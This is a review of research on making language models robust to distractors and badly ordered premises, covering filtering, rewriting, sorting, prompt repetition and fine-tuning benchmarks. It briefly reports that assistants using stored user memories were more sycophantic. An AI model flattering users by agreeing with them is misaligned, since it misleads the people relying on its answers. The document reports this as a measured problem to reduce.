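System 2 Attention identifies what is irrelevant and rewrites the text in one step, so it is hard to tell which part failed when the answer is wrong. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) separated these two tasks in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*. They also built a harder benchmark, GSMIR, because they found the distractors in GSM-IC had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

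GSMIR consists of 500 problems from GSM8K, each with one sentence added using one of four templates. Three templates add an irrelevant integer, ratio or percentage, and the fourth adds an opinion. For example, in a problem where Enrique sold 6 shirts, the added sentence says that Enrique insists an average of 7 shirts a day is the best way to maximise profit. The added sentences relate to the story and usually mention its characters or their relatives and classmates. With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k fell from 77.8 percent on the original problems to 55.2 percent on GSMIR.

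They then asked the model directly whether each problem contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. The model identified the irrelevant sentence about three quarters of the time. In 538 cases, the model had solved the original problem with a chain of thought but failed once the irrelevant sentence was added. It could name the irrelevant information when asked in 378 of these cases, or 70 percent.

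Jiang and colleagues conclude that models can identify irrelevant information but cannot exclude it by themselves. The first claim is well supported. The model's recognition rate for distractors was only a few points lower in the 538 failures than in the benchmark as a whole, and it should have been much lower if the errors came mainly from not recognising distractors. The second claim is less certain, because the model identified the distractors in a separate call that told it to look for them. It may not have noticed them while solving the problems.

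Their remedy, Analysis to Filtration prompting, makes the model look first:

1. The researchers choose ten exemplars, six with an irrelevant sentence and four without. The model splits each into clauses and explains whether each clause is relevant, and the researchers attach the correct verdict.
2. Guided by these exemplars, the model analyses a new problem in the same way and names the irrelevant information, if there is any.
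3. Another prompt tells the model to write out the problem without that information. A program could not simply cut the sentence, because the model often names it in a shortened form.
4. The model solves the edited problem with any of the usual prompts.

The exemplars come from GSM-IC and GSM8K, so the model cannot learn GSMIR's templates from them. The table compares the filter with Shi and colleagues' instruction. All figures are percentages.

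| Model and prompt style | Clean accuracy | No remedy | Instruction | Filter | Recovery by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain of thought | 79.3 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 74.9 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, step by step, no exemplar | 75.6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 71.0 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, least-to-most | 73.4 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 69.9 | 79 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, chain of thought | 77.8 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 42 |
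| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, step by step, no exemplar | 77.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 70.2 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, least-to-most | 75.9 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 72.4 | 82 |

The filter recovered most of the loss in five of the six rows. In the remaining row, chain-of-thought prompting with the 16k model, it recovered 42 percent, half of what it recovered with the closely related standard model. Nothing in the design explains the difference, so it would be unwise to rely too much on any single row. The instruction lowered accuracy in five rows. Jiang and colleagues suspect that, because the distractors were so close to the topic, a model told to ignore text without analysing it also ignored facts it needed.

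The analysis step correctly identified the irrelevant information in 78.9 percent of problems, missed it in 18.9 percent and flagged something else in 2.2 percent. The last figure suggests that the filter seldom deletes a fact the solution needs. However, every test problem contained a distractor, and the results do not include the filter's accuracy on the original problems, so it is unknown whether filtering lowers accuracy when there is nothing to remove.

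The distractors the filter misses seem to be about as harmful as the rest, although Jiang and colleagues also argue that they are often harmless. Their evidence is that the model solved 45 to 57 percent of the problems with missed distractors, depending on the prompt style. With the same prompts and no filter, it solved 50 to 57 percent of all the GSMIR problems.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that irrelevant facts don't have to be removed from a problem before the model answers. Their method names the irrelevant facts but leaves them in the problem, and they compared it with a version that deletes the same facts. With naming, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 92.7 percent of the two-step GSM-IC problems and 88.6 percent of the longer ones. With deletion, it solved 89.2 and 84.8 percent, hardly better than the 89.2 and 84.4 percent it solved with a general instruction to ignore irrelevant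 information.

Wu and colleagues explain that some of the judgements were wrong, and that a model can still use a wrongly labelled fact if it stays in the prompt. That is plausible, but with naming, the model also reads the judgements before it solves the problem, which may itself help. A fairer comparison would delete the irrelevant facts and keep the judgements about the other facts in the prompt.

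This result is compatible with Weston and Sukhbaatar's quiz results, in which accuracy fell when the original text stayed in the prompt. They warned the model only that the original might be biased, without identifying the biased part, whereas Wu and colleagues identified each irrelevant fact. A specific label may be enough to stop an irrelevant number from affecting the answer, while a vague warning is not enough to counter a user's opinion. No experiment has tested both kinds of label on both kinds of distractor.

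### Listing the facts first

In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) present a more recent version of the rewrite that turns the problem into a list. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of models that think at length before answering, and suspected that these models waste effort by sorting out the facts and reasoning about them at the same time.

In one example, an apple costs $2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to buy fruit to eat more healthily. The question asks for the total cost of two apples and two pears. A first call to the model extracts the price of an apple, the relative price of a pear, and the question as a numbered or labelled list. It does no calculation and leaves out the detail about Eve's diet. A second call receives only this list, with instructions to reason step by step and cite the number of each fact it uses.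 A pear costs $3, so the total is 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = $10. The citations make it easier to trace a mistake to a missing or garbled fact.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models of four sizes, with lists written either by the same model or by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The models used about a third as many tokens as with ordinary step-by-step prompting on simple word problems, and about half as many on harder sets. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the largest model used about 2,300 tokens per problem with GPT-5 mini's lists and 4,400 with the original text, at the same accuracy. The lists averaged 126 tokens.

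Some of the saving came from the wording of the instructions. With the same short instruction in both conditions, the 14-billion-parameter model used about 3,100 tokens with the list and 4,200 with the original problem, a difference of about 1,100. The difference had been about 2,500 tokens when the list came with the full instructions and the original problem with the standard prompt. The list's exact format mattered little. A plain numbered list worked as well as one with computer-readable tags, and an unnumbered list took 12.6 percent more tokens.

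These results are better evidence that filtering saves computation than that it protects against distractors. The researchers added no distractors to the problems, which contained only the incidental detail that word problems usually have. They also counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, so a method could make a model less reliable on a single attempt without lowering the score.

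They also gave the 14-billion-parameter model the original question alongside the list. Compared with the list alone, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, or four problems, and the model wrote 19 percent more tokens. With System 2 Attention, by contrast, keeping the original lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, but those quiz prompts contained an opinion that could mislead the model again. The mathematics problems contained nothing so harmful, and keeping them could restore a detail that the list had lost, such as a request to give the answer as a percentage. Whether to keep the original therefore depends on whether it is more likely to mislead the model or to supply a detail the extraction missed.

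The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, extracted a valid list less than 2 percent of the time. When the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned from the small model's lists, it solved only 41.2 percent of MATH-500. Struppek and colleagues recommend having a large model write the short list and a small one do the long reasoning. On problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose questions are already concise, lists still saved tokens but slightly lowered accuracy, though with 30 problems in each set, that drop could be due to chance.

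Two older prompts that tell the model to pick out the important conditions first, without a separate call or a fixed format, had no noticeable effect on accuracy or length in these tests. But cleaning the text within a single call can work for other kinds of noise. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that telling a reasoning model to remove stray characters scattered through a problem before solving it raised accuracy from 57.5 to 72.8 percent. Including an example of how to remove them raised it to 78.8 percent. These gains are weak evidence that the method would work on distractors like Max's books, because stray characters make a problem hard to read but don't add a number that the model could use by mistake.

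### Filtering errors and stored memories

Filtering can also help recent reasoning models when the context contains mistakes. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), errors in the context cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on problems from the 2025 AIME, a math competition, from 51.9 to 20.7 percent. Filtering the context first raised accuracy to 50.5 percent, and revising the context raised it to 54.3 percent. For Nemotron-7B, a smaller open model from Nvidia, errors cut accuracy from 67.8 to 37.0 percent. Filtering raised it to 76.0 percent, but revising raised it only to 48.6 percent. The smaller model may not have been good enough at revising, which can leave old errors in place or introduce new ones.

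Assistants that remember their users extract notes from past conversations, store them and add some to later prompts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares this with giving the model the chat history. Versions that used the extracted notes were on average 2.38 times as sycophantic on science questions and 1.55 times as sycophantic on moral ones. Extraction also filters text, but it selects for information about the user, which makes the model more likely to agree with them.

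Summarising the stored notes before use cut sycophancy to 45 percent of the memory system's normal rate on the science questions and 57 percent on the moral ones. Shorter summaries were not consistently better than longer ones, so the benefit seems to come from how a summary presents the information or which details it omits, rather than from how much text it removes.

Sentences can also be selected by their measured influence on the output instead of by prompting a model to choose them. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) compares original, summarised and filtered passages for questions that require combining several facts. Its filter uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and keeps the most influential sentences. This avoids copying errors because the model does not rewrite anything. However,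 a distractor that leads the model to a wrong answer is also very influential, so the filter could keep it even though it is irrelevant.

### Training the filter into the model

System 2 Attention requires two model calls for every question. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested training a model to give the improved answer directly, and Weston tested this the following year with colleagues at Meta in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They call the procedure distillation, which normally means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but here the model is trained on its own outputs.

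The researchers used 6,668 quiz questions that included users' opinions, and they needed no answer key. LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered each question 20 times with System 2 Attention, then read its answers and composed the one most consistent with them. The researchers then trained the model to produce that answer directly from the original question, including the opinion. The training data did not include the questions as rewritten by System 2 Attention.

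The test had 350 questions with an opinion and 50 without. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy with an opinion (%) | Accuracy without an opinion (%) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 51.6 | 73.8 | 165 |
| System 2 Attention | 76.0 | 69.3 | 147 |
| Distilled model | 81.3 | 78.6 | 56 |
| Distilled without the consistency step | 78.6 | 75.3 | 58 |

System 2 Attention greatly reduced the harm from opinions but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on questions without them. The method may therefore reduce accuracy on clean input, although with 50 questions the difference is about two questions per run. The distilled model was more accurate than its teacher on both sets and generated little more than a third as many tokens. Despite its extra call, System 2 Attention used fewer tokens than the model without a remedy because opinions tended to make the model's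 answers longer.

Part of the gain may come from training on thousands of similar questions rather than from filtering, since the distilled model also improved on questions without an opinion. Yu and colleagues ran a control on a different task, joining the last letters of words. Training the model on its own unaided answers raised accuracy from 30.0 to 69.5 percent, while training it on answers from a two-step method raised it to 98.0 percent. The results for opinions include no such control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required the rewrites. The test also used the same kinds of comment as the training, and a model that has learned to discount "I think the answer is" may still be misled by an irrelevant fact.

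Arithmetic is harder to distil. Yu and colleagues tried to train a model to answer GSM8K problems without writing a chain of thought, using the answers it had reached with one. Its accuracy was 52.8 percent with a chain of thought and 7.1 percent without one after the training. A model that has to solve arithmetic problems containing irrelevant text in one call will therefore probably need to write out its reasoning. It could still learn to skip rewriting the problem first, if the training paired each original problem with a full solution written from the filtered version.

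## Reordering premises and repeating the problem

Filtering out irrelevant text doesn't help when every sentence matters but the sentences are in an awkward order. One view is that much of a model's difficulty with such problems comes from reading the text only once, from left to right. One remedy is to put the premises in a better order before the model answers. Another is to include the whole problem twice in the prompt, so that the model can use the first copy as it encodes the second.

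### How much order matters

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of order with logic problems built from nonsense words. Each problem gives some facts, such as "Alice is duve", some rules, such as "If duve, then dax", and a conclusion to prove. Every conclusion is true, but a model gets credit only if each step of its proof is valid, so it can't score by guessing. The proofs need 4 to 12 rules, and there are 200 problems for each proof length. Each problem has 15 versions, combining five orders with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules.

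Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of the rules matches forward order, the order in which the proof uses them. It is the share of rule pairs that appear in the same order as in the proof, minus the share that appear in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for forward order, −1 for the exact reverse, and about 0 for an order unrelated to the proof. The table shows the percentage of 12-rule problems each model proved when there were no distracting rules.

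| Model | Forward (1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With four rules, order made almost no difference to GPT-4-turbo, which succeeded on 99.0 percent of proofs in forward order and 98.8 percent in shuffled orders. With 12 rules, shuffling lowered its success rate by 12 to 20.5 points, and the model made up facts in 10 to 12.5 percent of its proofs, compared with 1.5 percent in forward order.

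PaLM 2-L did worse the further the rules were from forward order, as the left-to-right view predicts. GPT-4-turbo instead did worst when three quarters of the pairs were still in the right order, and better when the whole list was reversed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reversed list suits backward chaining, which starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that would establish it. A reversed list may also help because the next rule is always the one just above, which makes it easy to find.

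Distracting rules lowered accuracy more than shuffling did. When Chen and colleagues added ten distracting rules to the 12-rule problems, GPT-4-turbo proved 57.5 percent with the needed rules in forward order and 40.0 percent with them shuffled. Without distracting rules, it proved 80.8 percent of the shuffled problems. A perfect filter would therefore have raised its accuracy on the hardest version from 40.0 to 80.8 percent, recovering 72 percent of the lost accuracy. A perfect sort that left the distracting rules in place would have raised it to 57.5 percent, recovering 31 percent. The figures for PaLM 2-L are similar.

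The position of the needed rules in the prompt had almost no effect. When those rules were in forward order, PaLM 2-L proved 67 to 68 percent of 8-rule problems, whether the rules came before, among or after ten distracting ones. But these prompts have at most 300 tokens, and position may matter more in a long document.

### Reordered word problems

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 pairs of school math word problems. Each pair has a GSM8K problem of at least five sentences and a version that reorders the sentences but keeps the final question and the answer the same. GPT-4-turbo solved 94.1 percent of the originals and 85.0 percent of the reordered problems. Scores fell from 86.4 to 79.5 percent for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5 to 69.1 percent for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and from 67.3 to 51.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo.

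In one pair of problems, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, which makes 50 bills. The reordered version says that after getting home he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. It mentions only at the end that he lost 10 bills on the way home. He therefore got home with 40 bills, kept 20 of them ($400), and ended with $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. The incorrect solution that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end and gets 290. Mistakes about the order of events made up 45 percent of GPT-4-turbo's new errors.

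These drops are larger than an arbitrary change of order would cause, because a program tried different orders of each problem until a model failed, and the researchers based their rewriting on that order whenever the answer stayed the same. The original order is not always the best one. The published percentages imply that GPT-3.5-turbo failed about 52 reordered problems that it had solved in their original order, but also solved about 18 that it had originally failed.

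### Order effects in newer models

The models in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024. More recent studies suggest that order still matters in some settings, but they don't repeat the comparison between forward and shuffled order.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the comparisons changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This small change is not evidence against an order effect, because both versions were in random order and should have the same average accuracy even if order matters a great deal.

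Their results for GPT-5.4 are more informative. At high reasoning effort, it answered 99.9 percent of questions correctly over lines of 4 to 1,024 people, compared with 77.1 percent without reasoning. Sorting the shuffled premises could therefore barely improve its accuracy at high effort. The task is easier than it looks, though, because a single comparison settles the question without a chain of reasoning. If Amy stands at one end and is in front of anybody, she must be at the front. With 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0 percent, but only 65.0 percent on an equivalent version that phrased some comparisons the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy"). These 2,048-person problems also differed from the shorter ones in presentation.

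A model can answer accurately while still representing the order of the premises internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small open models chains of number rules, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with distracting chains. Each problem appeared in 50 orders. The more accurate models' internal vectors distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. This is only a correlation across models, and for three-step problems it was no longer statistically significant once Tao controlled for model size.

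No single order is best for every kind of inference, either. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences that combine a generic premise with a specific one and hold by default but allow exceptions. In one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0 to about 80 percent but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit fallacies common among people.

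Sorting whole premises would not solve the problem of changed word order within a sentence. Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, rearranged groups of words in Hindi and Malayalam, two languages with fairly free word order. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on Hindi GSM8K problems fell from 84.0 to 73.6 percent.

### Sorting the premises

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a method that both filters and sorts the premises. To find where a model goes wrong, they first scored each attention weight by multiplying it by how strongly the model's prediction error responds to it. In the first five layers of Llama-2-13B-Chat, the premise that should start the proof had the strongest influence on the first reasoning step in 65 percent of problems when the input was sorted and free of distractors.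 The share was 18 percent when the premises were shuffled and 16 percent when irrelevant ones were added. So the model seems to have trouble finding where to begin. In the last five layers the shares were much closer together, at 36, 27 and 19 percent.

Their method, Concise and Organized Perception, has four steps:

1. **Link.** The premises become a graph, with an arrow wherever one premise bears on another. For formal rules, the model first extracts the conditions and the conclusion of each rule, and a link joins two rules when the conclusion of one satisfies a condition of the other. For ordinary prose, the model names the statements that should follow each statement, or writes "None".
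2. **Select.** Starting from the question, the method follows the links to a fixed depth and drops every premise it doesn't reach. Liu and colleagues call the result a mind map.
3. **Sort.** The method writes out the remaining premises in the order in which the reasoning needs them. If there are several separate routes to the question, it writes a separate version of the problem for each.
4. **Ask.** The model answers the rewritten problem with an ordinary chain of thought. If there are several versions, it takes them one at a time until one gives a definite answer.

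Suppose the only known fact is that the gate is open, the question is whether Sam is late, and there are five rules:

1. If the dog is muddy, it needs a bath.
2. If the dog is out, the cat is hiding.
3. If the dog needs a bath, Sam is late.
4. If the gate is open, the dog is out.
5. If the dog is out, it is muddy.

The search starts from "Sam is late", which is the conclusion of rule 3. Rule 3 requires that the dog needs a bath, which is the conclusion of rule 1. Rule 1 requires a muddy dog (rule 5), rule 5 requires the dog to be out (rule 4), and rule 4 requires an open gate, which is the known fact. None of these steps depends on the cat, so the search leaves out rule 2, even though it is about the same dog. The rewritten problem gives the fact and then rules 4, 5, 1 and 3, so a model can apply the rules in the order they appear.

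### What sorting gained

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three main kinds of problem. ProofWriter has machine-written facts and rules about animals and people, and its hardest subset has proofs of up to five steps. FOLIO has logic problems in more natural English. DI-GSM, which the team made, has 132 longer GSM8K problems with the sentences shuffled and two or three irrelevant statements added. The table gives accuracy in percent.

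| Model | Method | ProofWriter | FOLIO | DI-GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | 77.3 | 60 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction to ignore irrelevant text | 76.5 | 62 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | System 2 Attention | 73.3 | 63 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | Concise and Organized Perception | 96.5 | 65 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 65.7 | 65 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Instruction to ignore irrelevant text | 66.7 | 66 | 84.1 |
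| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | System 2 Attention | 57.3 | 67 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Concise and Organized Perception | 94.5 | 68 | 86.4 |

The gains on ProofWriter are very large, but those on FOLIO and DI-GSM are hardly distinguishable from noise. On the 100 FOLIO problems tested, GPT-4o solved five more with the method than with a chain of thought, and Claude solved three more. On DI-GSM, GPT-4o solved two more and Claude one more. Weaker models gained more, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 43.2 to 52.3 percent on DI-GSM. System 2 Attention, which deletes text without sorting it, lowered the accuracy of both models in the table on DI-GSM and ProofWriter.

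Separate steps seem to be necessary. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 53.2 percent of ProofWriter problems when Liu and colleagues had it sort and filter them in a single step, guided by examples. It solved about as many with a chain of thought (53.5 percent), and 88.7 percent with the full method.

The method was much better at filtering DI-GSM than at sorting it. Of the 322 irrelevant statements, only nine remained. Kendall's tau, measured against the order of the original problems, rose from −0.05 to 0.43, which means that more than a quarter of the pairs still stood the other way round. (Some of those pairs may be harmless, since a problem can have several good orders.)

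GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 71 of the 132 problems with this method, compared with 91 when given the original problems without distractors. It failed 35 that it could solve in their original form. In these, the model had left a necessary premise without any links (13 problems), linked premises in the wrong order (10), discarded a necessary premise while building the mind map (10), or left a necessary premise out of its list of links (2). One of the 35 problems asks how many small jelly beans Grandpa can eat. He can eat twice as many medium beans as large ones, and three small beans count as one medium bean. The rewritten problem left out the statement that 75 large beans fill him up, which is needed to work out the answer, 75 × 2 × 3 = 450.

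### Does sorting require solving?

Putting premises in the order of a proof seems to require finding the proof first. This objection is largely correct for simple if-then rules. In the example, the search had already shown that Sam is late by the time it reached the open gate, so the model only had to write out the steps.

Forward chaining, a standard algorithm, doesn't need the sorted list. It goes through the rules, applies each one whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. With the five rules above, the first pass applies rules 4 and 5, so the dog is out and muddy. The second pass applies rules 1, 2 and 3, so Sam is late. Each pass that adds a fact applies at least one new rule, so a list of n rules needs at most n such passes. A few lines of code would solve every problem in Chen and colleagues' logic benchmark, with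 the rules in any order and any number of distracting rules, once the text was in a form the code could read.

On ProofWriter, Liu and colleagues' model produces almost exactly that form when it extracts each rule's conditions and conclusion, though some rules contain negations, which need a little more care. Their results don't include the obvious comparison, a program that runs forward chaining on the same extracted rules. Without it, the 96.5 percent result is better evidence that GPT-4o can extract rules accurately than that it reasons better with sorted premises.

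Liu and colleagues also tested LogicLM, which has a model translate the problem into formal logic and then passes the result to a solver. With GPT-4o, LogicLM solved only 68.3 percent of the ProofWriter problems, fewer than plain chain of thought. LAMBADA, which uses a model for each step of a backward search, solved 72.0 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It used about 25 calls and 21,900 tokens for a five-step problem, compared with about four calls and 2,400 tokens for Concise and Organized Perception.

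Sorting also requires less than solving when the premises are in ordinary language. One example in Liu and colleagues' prompt describes three trees. The middle one is two thirds the height of the tallest, the tallest is 150 feet, and the shortest is half the size of the middle one. A model can sort these statements by recognizing that the first depends on the second and the third depends on the first, without calculating that the trees are 150, 100 and 50 feet tall. In the problem about Thomas, it would be enough to notice that he lost the bills before he got home. No general solver does this, because the hard part is understanding the text.

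The evidence for sorting is weakest on tasks where a solver can't replace it, since strong models gained so little on FOLIO and DI-GSM. Chen and colleagues discuss an early version of the method and object that this kind of preprocessing has to be designed separately for each task. The prompts support this objection, because Liu and colleagues wrote different linking instructions and examples for logic rules, for FOLIO and for word problems.

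### Reading the problem twice

Repeating the problem avoids having to choose the best premise order. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called RE2 in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The prompt gives the question, then "Read the question again:", then the question a second time. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can follow.

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so repeating the problem lets every token in the second copy draw on the whole problem. In the example about Sam, rule 1 comes before rule 5, so in the first copy the model encodes "the dog is muddy" before it has read what would make the dog muddy or that the question is about Sam. When it encodes rule 1 in the second copy, it can use both. Xu and colleagues found in the attention weights of a Llama 2 model that tokens in the second copy attended to words in the first copy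 that come later in the problem.

"Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested RE2, which repeats the question in the prompt, on 14 datasets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, RE2 raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003 from 59.0 to 61.6 percent, of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 78.8 to 80.6, and of Llama-2-70B from 49.7 to 56.7. Most other results were also small gains, with exceptions such as a 4.8-point loss for Llama-2-70B on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest with two or three copies of the question and fell with more, perhaps because the model began to repeat the question instead of answering it.

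Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt with no linking words between the copies. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in ten benchmark settings each. When they asked the models not to reason before answering, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. Their threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

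Fourteen of the 70 tests used two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method at its best. In one task, a model reads 50 names and must give the 25th, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3 to 97.3 percent. Even if all 14 were wins, the other 56 tests, which used ordinary benchmarks, included 33 wins.

Two further results support the attention explanation. When Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the length of a repeated prompt, accuracy did not improve, so length alone isn't the cause. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. In that order, a model given the prompt only once has to encode the options without any information from the question.

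Repeating the problem adds little response time, because a model processes input tokens in parallel and writes its answer one token at a time. Repetition did not make the answers longer, and response times rose only for the Claude models on very long prompts.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repeating the prompt then significantly improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1, and made no significant difference in the other 22. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating parts of the question, so the model already does some of the repetition itself. Repeating the prompt is therefore likely to add little for a current model that reasons by default.

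### Failed replications

This difference may explain why an earlier attempt to replicate RE2 mostly failed. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested six models on 750 hand-checked tasks. Re-reading significantly helped Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B, but not GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3 Opus. The models were free to reason before answering, and Vaugrante and colleagues note that the latest ones seemed to do so without being asked. The results for those models are therefore best compared with Leviathan and colleagues' 22 ties, not their 47 wins.

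The test was also too small to rule out a modest gain. Claude 3 Opus improved by 2 points, about the size of many of the gains that Xu and colleagues reported, but this was not significant with 750 tasks. Xu and colleagues ran 112 experiments, each on a whole dataset. Vaugrante and colleagues misread this as 112 tasks and criticise the original study for using so few.

Sagi Shaier's *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports another negative result. According to Leviathan and colleagues, Shaier repeated only the question part of the prompt and found no gain. The attention account would predict this if the question came after the context, because the facts would still appear only once, before the question, and the model would encode them without it.

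### Repetition with distractors or shuffled premises

None of these studies of repetition added distractors or shuffled the premises. Leviathan and colleagues came closest, by comparing prompts that put the answer options before the question with prompts that put them after it. It is therefore unknown how much repeating a problem would restore the accuracy lost to distractors or bad premise order.

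Repeating the problem may not make distractors less harmful, because it copies them too. In the simplified attention calculation, the useful token got a weight of 0.44 when a distractor scored as high as it did. If every token appears twice with the same score, the two useful copies together still get 0.44. Repetition can help only if the second copies get better scores than the first. This is possible because the model encodes the second copies after reading the question, but a distractor that resembles the question might gain as much as the useful text.

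The case for repetition is stronger when the problem is order. *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) studies questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. It reports that models struggle when the documents come in the wrong order, and that repeating the context improves results significantly. If a model needs document A before document B but reads B first, repeating the context produces the sequence B, A, B, A, in which A is followed by B.

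Longer chains may need many more copies. A reader who goes through the text once and can apply a rule only on reaching it would need another copy each time the next rule they need comes earlier in the list than the last one they used. For the five rules about the dog, two copies are enough, because the reader can use rules 4 and 5 in the first and rules 1 and 3 in the second. A chain of 12 rules would need 6.5 copies on average if the rules were in random order, and 12 if they were in reverse order.

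A language model is less limited than this reader because it can look back at any earlier premise while it writes. If repetition helps by letting the model encode each premise with the rest of the problem in context, two copies should be enough for a chain of any length, whereas further copies should keep helping if the benefit comes from reading the premises in a usable order. Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies often did much better than two on their list tasks but about the same on most benchmarks. A good test would be to give a model two, three or more copies of each of Chen and colleagues' shuffled-rule problems and compare the results with those for the forward order.

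## Fine-tuning on problems that contain distractors or shuffled premises

Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on inputs paired with the desired outputs, changes the model itself, whereas filtering, sorting and repetition change only the text. If models are distractible because their training problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, training on problems with distractors should remove most of their distractibility.

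Researchers can test this idea by training copies of one model on sets of problems that differ in their distractors, then comparing the copies. Commercial models are a poor test because outsiders don't know what their training data contained. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares copies trained on program-generated problems.

### How GSM-DC builds and checks a problem

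Their benchmark is called Grade School Math with Distracting Context, or GSM-DC. The program writes each problem in four steps:

1. **Draw a graph.** Each point is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first. No chain of arrows leads back to its start, so no quantity depends on itself.
2. **Fix the solution.** The program finds a path of 2 to 22 steps that ends at the quantity the question will ask for.
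3. **Add distractors.** These are quantities off the path. A distractor may depend on quantities in the solution, but nothing in the solution depends on a distractor, so the answer stays the same.
4. **Write the text.** Every quantity gets a name, and every dependency becomes a sentence built from a template. The program mixes the irrelevant sentences in with the relevant ones.

In one GSM-DC problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets on the Arts Campus. Ordinary arithmetic gives 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets and 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. The expected answer is 1 because GSM-DC keeps its numbers small by using arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5.

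The problem also has two distractors. One gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which affects nothing else. The other defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus as the sum of all three quantities in the solution. A model that calculates this sum does unnecessary work, but it can still reach the right answer.

Solutions follow a fixed format, in which each line defines and calculates a quantity, so a program can check them. Path accuracy is the share of problems for which the solution includes every necessary dependency and no unnecessary quantity, so calculating the number of Seafood Supermarkets would count as a failure. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be right. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini followed the correct path but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4 modulo 5. This error lowers step accuracy but has no obvious connection to distractors.

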